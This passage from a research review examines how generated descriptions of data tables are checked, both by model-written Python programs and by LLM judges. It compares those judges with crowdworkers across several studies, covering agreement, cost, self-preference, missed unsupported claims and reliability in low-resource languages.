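The results for all eight languages are another reason not to read much into the English gain. mT5-small scored 0.552 without blueprints, 0.542 with blueprints translated into the language of the description, and 0.525 with English blueprints. The drop with translated blueprints is the same size as the English gain, so it is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction.

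Haussmann blames poor translation and the models' failure to follow their own plans. In one case, the blueprint correctly gave 88% as the rate of antenatal care from a skilled provider in 2003, but the description left the figure out. A person comparing the two could see the omission immediately, but the average score doesn't reveal it.

### Running a program on the table

The program search in *TabFact* tried combinations of functions, but a language model can now write a program directly. Eida and colleagues used this method to check statements with "all", "most" and "no" from their four open models. GPT-5.5 created 100 tables, and each model wrote 20 statements per table and a Python function for each statement. The prompt for the functions included the column headers but not the values, so that a model could not write a function to fit particular numbers. Running each function on its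 table produced a true or false verdict with a short explanation.

Human annotators judged the statements for 30 tables from each model, 2,400 statements in all, and agreed with the programs on 91.2%. Agreement rose from 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The second figure sounds excellent, but annotators accepted 96.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's statements, so a check that accepted everything would have done almost as well. It is more useful to look at the two kinds of mistake separately, which the published percentages make possible:

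| Model | False statements | Caught by the programs | True statements | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 262 | 230 | 338 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 148 | 144 | 452 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46 | 44 | 554 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21 | 20 | 579 | 14 |

The programs from the three stronger models missed only seven of 215 false statements. Most of their mistakes were rejections of true statements, which also made up 172 of the 211 disagreements across all four models. An editor could use such a check to decide which sentences need a second look. But 28% of the 610 statements the programs rejected were true, so deleting every rejected sentence would discard many accurate ones.

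Running a program makes the arithmetic reliable, but the program still has to match the sentence's meaning. Llama 3.1 8B often got this wrong. It rejected "Most employees have a performance rating of 4.0 or higher" because one employee had 3.8, treating "most" as "all". It rejected a statement that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg of fertiliser because it counted such a farm as a violation. In at least eight disagreements, the explanation listed no violations but the verdict was "false".

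In this study, the same model wrote both the statement and its check, so a weak model produced more false statements and less reliable programs to catch them. Using the strongest model for all the checks would separate the two problems. Some tables also dropped out because a model failed to produce usable statements or programs. For GPT-OSS-20B, only 78 of the 100 tables remained.

Vague words are harder to handle. Eida and colleagues define "most" as more than half and "some" as at least one. In one of their tables, three of the six patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200, so it was false to say that "most patients older than 60" did. These rules are clear, but they don't settle whether a reader would accept "most" for 51%, or "some" when the true answer is "all". The prompt also discouraged words such as "likely" and "probably" unless the data strongly supported them. The study therefore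 provides little guidance on "few", "nearly" or "much higher", for which somebody would have to choose a threshold.

TaTA's rounding rule would raise the same issue. Annotators accept "two thirds" for 65%, but a program that tests for exact equality would reject it. The program needs some tolerance, but a tolerance wide enough for "two thirds" may be too wide for "66.7%".

Survey tables would also test whether a model correctly interprets what the rows represent. In Eida and colleagues' tables, each row is one patient, farm or employee, so a program can check "most" by counting rows. In the ownership table, each row is a kind of property, so a program must check "Most women do not own a home" by calculating 100 − 18 > 50. Other TaTA sentences, such as the claim that tradition limits women's ownership of land, give a program nothing to calculate. The correct verdict for these is "not attributable",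 which a program that returns only true or false can't report unless its author adds a third answer.

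## Language models as judges of table descriptions

A large language model can at least attempt to judge sentences that a program cannot check by calculation. Researchers give the model the table, the generated sentence and the annotators' instructions, and ask it for the judgment a person would otherwise make. They call a model used this way an LLM judge.

### Setting up a judge

Kasner and colleagues publish their full prompt, which very closely follows the instructions their crowdworkers read. It lists six types of error: contradictory, not checkable, misleading, incoherent, repetitive and other. Under the guidelines that follow, the judge should mark the whole wrong fact instead of a single word, skip anything doubtful, ignore subjective phrases such as "a lightweight smartphone", and accept 11°C for 10.71°C. The prompt even keeps the instruction not to consult Google or ChatGPT. It ends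 with the data and the text to be judged.

The model returns a list of errors, each with a short reason, the exact wrong words and the number of the error type. A program then finds those words in the text. For "Only 40% of women own a house", a correct answer would have one entry, with the reason that the table gives 18% for women, the words "40%" and the number for "contradictory".

Other teams ask less of their judges. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had judges score faithfulness from 1 to 5 and add a comment. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, used yes/no questions about unsupported facts, wrong names or values, and wrong relations. TaTA's two questions would fit the yes/no format unchanged.

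The wording of the prompt affects a model's judgments a good deal. Kasner and colleagues compared several versions on 84 texts they had annotated. Without the detailed guidelines, the agreement with these annotations (F1) of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.09, because the model argued that real errors were not errors and left them unmarked. Five worked examples helped Llama but made DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, slightly worse, so only the guidelines helped both models.

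### FreshTab and the drop that people did not find

*FreshTab* tests models on tables they are unlikely to have seen in training. It collects Wikipedia tables about events that happened, or from pages created, after the models' training ended. The paper uses tables from February to May 2025. One set of 100 has the same mix of subjects as an older benchmark, LoTNLG, in which 73 of 100 tables are about sport. Another set of 200 is evenly divided between sport, politics, culture and everything else.

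Crowdworkers marked errors in statements that four models generated for 50 tables from each set. Every table also came with a statement about a different table, to catch workers who were not reading. Llama 3.3 received a prompt as close as possible to the workers' instructions, and its verdicts correlated with the workers' at 0.53, compared with 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX.

The main conclusion depended on whether TAPAS or crowdworkers checked the statements. When the researchers told models which logical operation to use, TAPAS accepted 90% of Gemma 3's statements about the old tables but 77% of those about new tables on the same mix of subjects. Llama's rate fell from 87% to 77%. The crowdworkers, however, marked more errors in statements about the old tables (539 in 1,000 statements) than in those about the new tables with the same subjects (444 in 1,000) or the more varied set (480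 in 1,000). Only the TAPAS results, then, suggest that the models had memorised the old benchmark.

Part of the apparent drop may come from the design of the test. The operations for the old tables came from human-written statements, so they suited the tables, while those for the new tables were random. When the models could choose their own operations, Gemma's TAPAS score was almost the same for both sets of tables (87.2% and 87.0%), though Llama's still fell by about five points. The drop in TAPEX scores was smaller and was not statistically significant for any model until the mix of subjects also changed.

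The researchers noticed that the models wrote simpler statements about the new tables, such as which qualifying group France was in. Simple statements leave less room for error, so the human result doesn't prove that the models handled new tables equally well.

### Six models against qualified crowdworkers

Kasner and colleagues set a harder task, with texts of about 118 words on weather, mobile phones and football matches. Of 230 crowdworkers who took a qualifying test, 50 passed, and 45 of those annotated 1,200 texts. Six models annotated the same texts. The researchers later reviewed a sample of the annotations without knowing which person or model had produced them.

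| Annotator | Agreement with crowdworkers (F1, place and type) | Texts with no error marked | Annotations fully correct on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 5% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 7% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 22.5% | 39% |
| o3-mini | 0.33 | 36% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 44% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 | 29% | 67% |
| Crowdworkers | – | 29% | 45% |

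Claude, o3-mini and Gemini mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two crowdworkers. That is a low standard, since even the researchers reached an F1 of only 0.44 with one another on 12 texts. Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers, compared with $10.50 with Claude and $3.60 with o3-mini. o3-mini was also faster, taking 22 seconds per text instead of a crowdworker's 129.

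In the review, 48% of the models' annotations of these texts were fully correct, compared with 45% of the crowdworkers'. Neither figure is a good estimate of everyday accuracy. The researchers took three annotations of each error type from each model, so rare and subjective types counted as much as plain contradictions. Each model's percentage is based on only 18 annotations. The researchers also reviewed only passages that someone had marked, so the results don't show how many errors the models or the workers missed.

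The models often found a real problem but chose the wrong type. They marked rounded values as misleading and subjective phrases such as "long-lasting usage" as errors, even though their instructions were to ignore subjective statements and accept rounding in weather forecasts. A judge that treated rounding this way would reject "two thirds" as a description of 65%. Some mistakes were more basic. One model wrongly reported that the data had no wind speeds, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage was correct.

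All six models are now old, but a newer model could share the problem shown in the third column of the table. A developer counting the texts without errors would get 5% with GPT-4o as the judge and 44% with DeepSeek-R1.

### Two judges in the cross-domain study

Song and colleagues used two newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count errors in the output of 14 systems. The judges' counts correlated at 0.67 for single texts and 0.96 for the systems' averages. For single texts, they agreed best on statements that contradicted the data (0.68). The correlation was only 0.33 for misleading passages and 0.26 for claims that the data could not confirm. The low agreement on unconfirmed claims matters for TaTA, where unsupported sentences also count as failures.

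Three of the project's researchers then marked errors in 240 texts from four systems and five kinds of data. For each kind of data, Song and colleagues correlated the systems' average error counts from GPT-5.1 with those from people. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.94, but each is based on only four systems, so even 0.94 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had also used the judges' annotations to choose the inputs, so the sample contains more of the errors that a judge can find than a random sample would.

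The published counts for these 240 texts also make it possible to compare the number of errors per text:

| Data | Researchers | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Phone specifications | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Our World in Data charts | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Ice hockey matches | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Weather forecasts | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The judges found more errors than people did in the weather forecasts and fewer in the hockey reports. Much of the gap between the two judges on weather comes from the misleading category, where Gemini marked 57 passages and GPT-5.1 marked seven. The judges may well rank systems correctly, but their counts do not reliably estimate how many errors a text contains.

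### Stronger judges, and a bias that agreement hides

Kochelka and colleagues tested some of the strongest judges in these studies. Nine open models turned short lists of facts into text in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with around 25,000 speakers. Some lists were true, some had names or dates swapped with others of the same kind, and some described invented people and places. The researchers rated the faithfulness of 540 texts while refining the prompt and another 108 to test the finished version. Weighted kappa, the measure of agreement used below, corrects for chance and penalizes a four-point gap between ratings much more than a one-point gap.

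| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts | Same score as people, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 | 48% |

These results are encouraging for the best models. Claude Opus 5 was too expensive to use on all 102,492 texts, so the researchers used Kimi K3.

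DeepSeek's results suggest that a model can agree fairly well with human scores and still be unreliable for measuring an effect. On the first 540 texts, 81% of its scores were within one point of the human score, which many teams would accept. The researchers then compared how faithful models were when given true and false facts. False facts lowered faithfulness by 0.18 points in DeepSeek's scores, but by only 0.05 in Kimi's. A team that had used only DeepSeek would have reported a clear effect that was barely present in Kimi's scores.

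Even Kimi's small effect is doubtful. Kimi scored texts about true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but texts about swapped facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is about four times the effect the researchers were trying to measure. A model judging descriptions of survey tables might similarly give higher scores when the figures match what it learned in training, and its overall agreement with annotators would not reveal this.

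Priyanka and colleagues found another bias when they used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash as judges with reasoning switched off. The judges detected garbled names and contradictions far more often than plausible additions that the facts did not support. One researcher checked texts that two systems had written about the same 110 sets of facts. T5-large, an older model trained for the task, had garbled names or contradicted the facts in ten texts. DeepSeek detected all ten errors and GLM detected eight. Twelve other texts, nine of them by the prompted model Nemotron-3-Ultra, contained plausible but unsupported additions, and the judges flagged one of the twelve.

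The comparison between the systems changed because the judges had mostly measured contradictions, and Nemotron's faults were of a different kind. Such a judge might pass a sentence like "Women own less land because tradition stands in their way." The judges found faithfulness errors in 12 to 17.5% of T5-large's texts on the full test set and 3.5 to 8.5% of Nemotron's. In the human check, 14 of T5-large's 110 texts failed and nine of Nemotron's did, a difference that could be due to chance.

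### The argument for replacing annotators

Researchers accept a trained person's verdict largely because another trained person would probably give the same one. If a model agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, its verdict should be as good as another person's. Since o3-mini costs less than a hundredth as much as crowdworkers, the argument goes, it should judge the descriptions instead.

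The weakest step in validating a language model judge is inferring that it is correct because it agrees with human annotators. Suppose a text has ten errors and two annotators each find five at random. On average they share two or three, so their F1 is about 0.5. A judge that found all ten errors but also marked five correct passages would have an F1 of 0.5 with either annotator (precision 5/15, recall 5/5). It would agree with each annotator about as well as they agree with each other, despite making five mistakes that neither of them made. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. Among the model annotations that Kasner and colleagues judged correct, only 24% of the marked text overlapped with crowdworkers' annotations of the same type.

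The argument also holds only if a language model's errors are as harmless as a human annotator's. Annotators' random slips mostly average out over hundreds of sentences, but a model that overlooks unsupported additions does so in every text, which favours any system that makes many of them. A second judge helps only if it has different weaknesses, and both of the models that Priyanka and colleagues used overlooked unsupported additions.

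A judge may also favour its own output. *FreshTab* tested for this by comparing how well each judge's ratings correlated with people's on different models' statements. Gemma's correlation was 0.82 on its own statements and 0.43 to 0.61 on other models', while Llama's was 0.56 on its own and similar on the others'. The paper concluded that Llama had no bias towards itself, but correlation can't show this, because it stays the same if a judge raises its scores for all its own statements by the same amount.

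On the varied set of new tables, the Llama judge rated Llama's statements the most accurate of six models', whether or not the models chose the operation. But the crowdworkers marked more errors in Llama's statements (128) than in DeepSeek's (110) or Gemma's (109). They saw only a quarter of the tables and the gaps are small, so this is only a hint of favouritism. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the systems it assesses, as Priyanka and colleagues did.

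Defenders of LLM judges can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that human annotation is often poor too. Fewer than half of the crowdworkers' annotations in the review were fully correct, and Kasner and colleagues note that crowdworkers may increasingly use language models themselves. They conclude that models can't straightforwardly replace human annotators, but are a reasonable option where the alternative is crowdworkers. That position is sensible for ranking systems, but it gives less support for replacing a trained group, like the one that checked ToTTo, with an LLM judge.

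### Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá

None of these studies tested a judge on table descriptions in TaTA's African languages. *FreshTab* used Llama to score statements in German, French and Russian, and the results were close to those for English. But no speakers of those three languages checked the scores, so the judge may have been right in all four languages or too lenient in some.

The Upper Sorbian results show how a judge can become less dependable in a small language. Kimi and DeepSeek gave opposite extreme scores to 3,337 texts, with one scoring 1 and the other 5. About 80% of those texts were in Upper Sorbian, which made up only a quarter of the data. Many of the disagreements were about whether to accept text in the wrong language or with raw field names left in, so a clearer rule might settle some of them. However, none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian. They relied on its similarity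 to Czech and Slovak, which is enough to check a name or a date but probably not a subtle comparison.

For Swahili, there is some evidence from other tasks. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which presents a family of open multilingual judges, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge in Swahili was 80% on reasoning and 46% on safety. The largest M-Prometheus model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 76% and 95%. A judge can therefore be good at one task in a language and poor at another. These results don't show how well either model would compare a Swahili sentence with a table. *SSA-COMET* (2025) examines language models and trained metrics as judges of translation into and out of African languages, but a translation judge compares two sentences and doesn't have to identify which table row a percentage comes from.

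Researchers could first test language models as judges on TaTA, whose annotators judged 6,124 sentences in eight languages. A cheap model such as o3-mini could assess them all for about $22. As with StATA, researchers should compare the model's judgments with people's separately for each system and each language, so that the small models' gibberish and the annotators' uneven strictness don't distort the result. They could also give the judge accurate translations of the same sentence and see whether its verdict changes.

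### Having people review the judge's work

Kasner and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model marks possible errors and people correct its annotations. This should work well against false alarms, because a reviewer who sees "two thirds" marked as wrong can find 65% in the table and remove the mark in a few seconds.

Giving reviewers a model's list of suspected errors works less well against errors the model misses, because the reviewers have less reason to search the rest of the text. Priyanka and colleagues recognise a related problem in their own study. The researcher who made the final decisions could see the judges' explanations, which may have influenced the rulings. Any error that both the first annotator and the judges missed also went undetected, so the judges' true detection rates may be lower than the published ones.

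A better design is to have people check a random sample of the sentences the judge passed, without seeing its output. Suppose a judge passes 900 of 1,000 sentences and annotators find five errors among 100 of those. The best estimate is that 45 of the 900 are wrong, but with a sample this small the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 100. Checking 100 short sentences would take one person five or six hours at the pace ToTTo's annotators eventually reached. The sample would have to include every language the judge will be used on.
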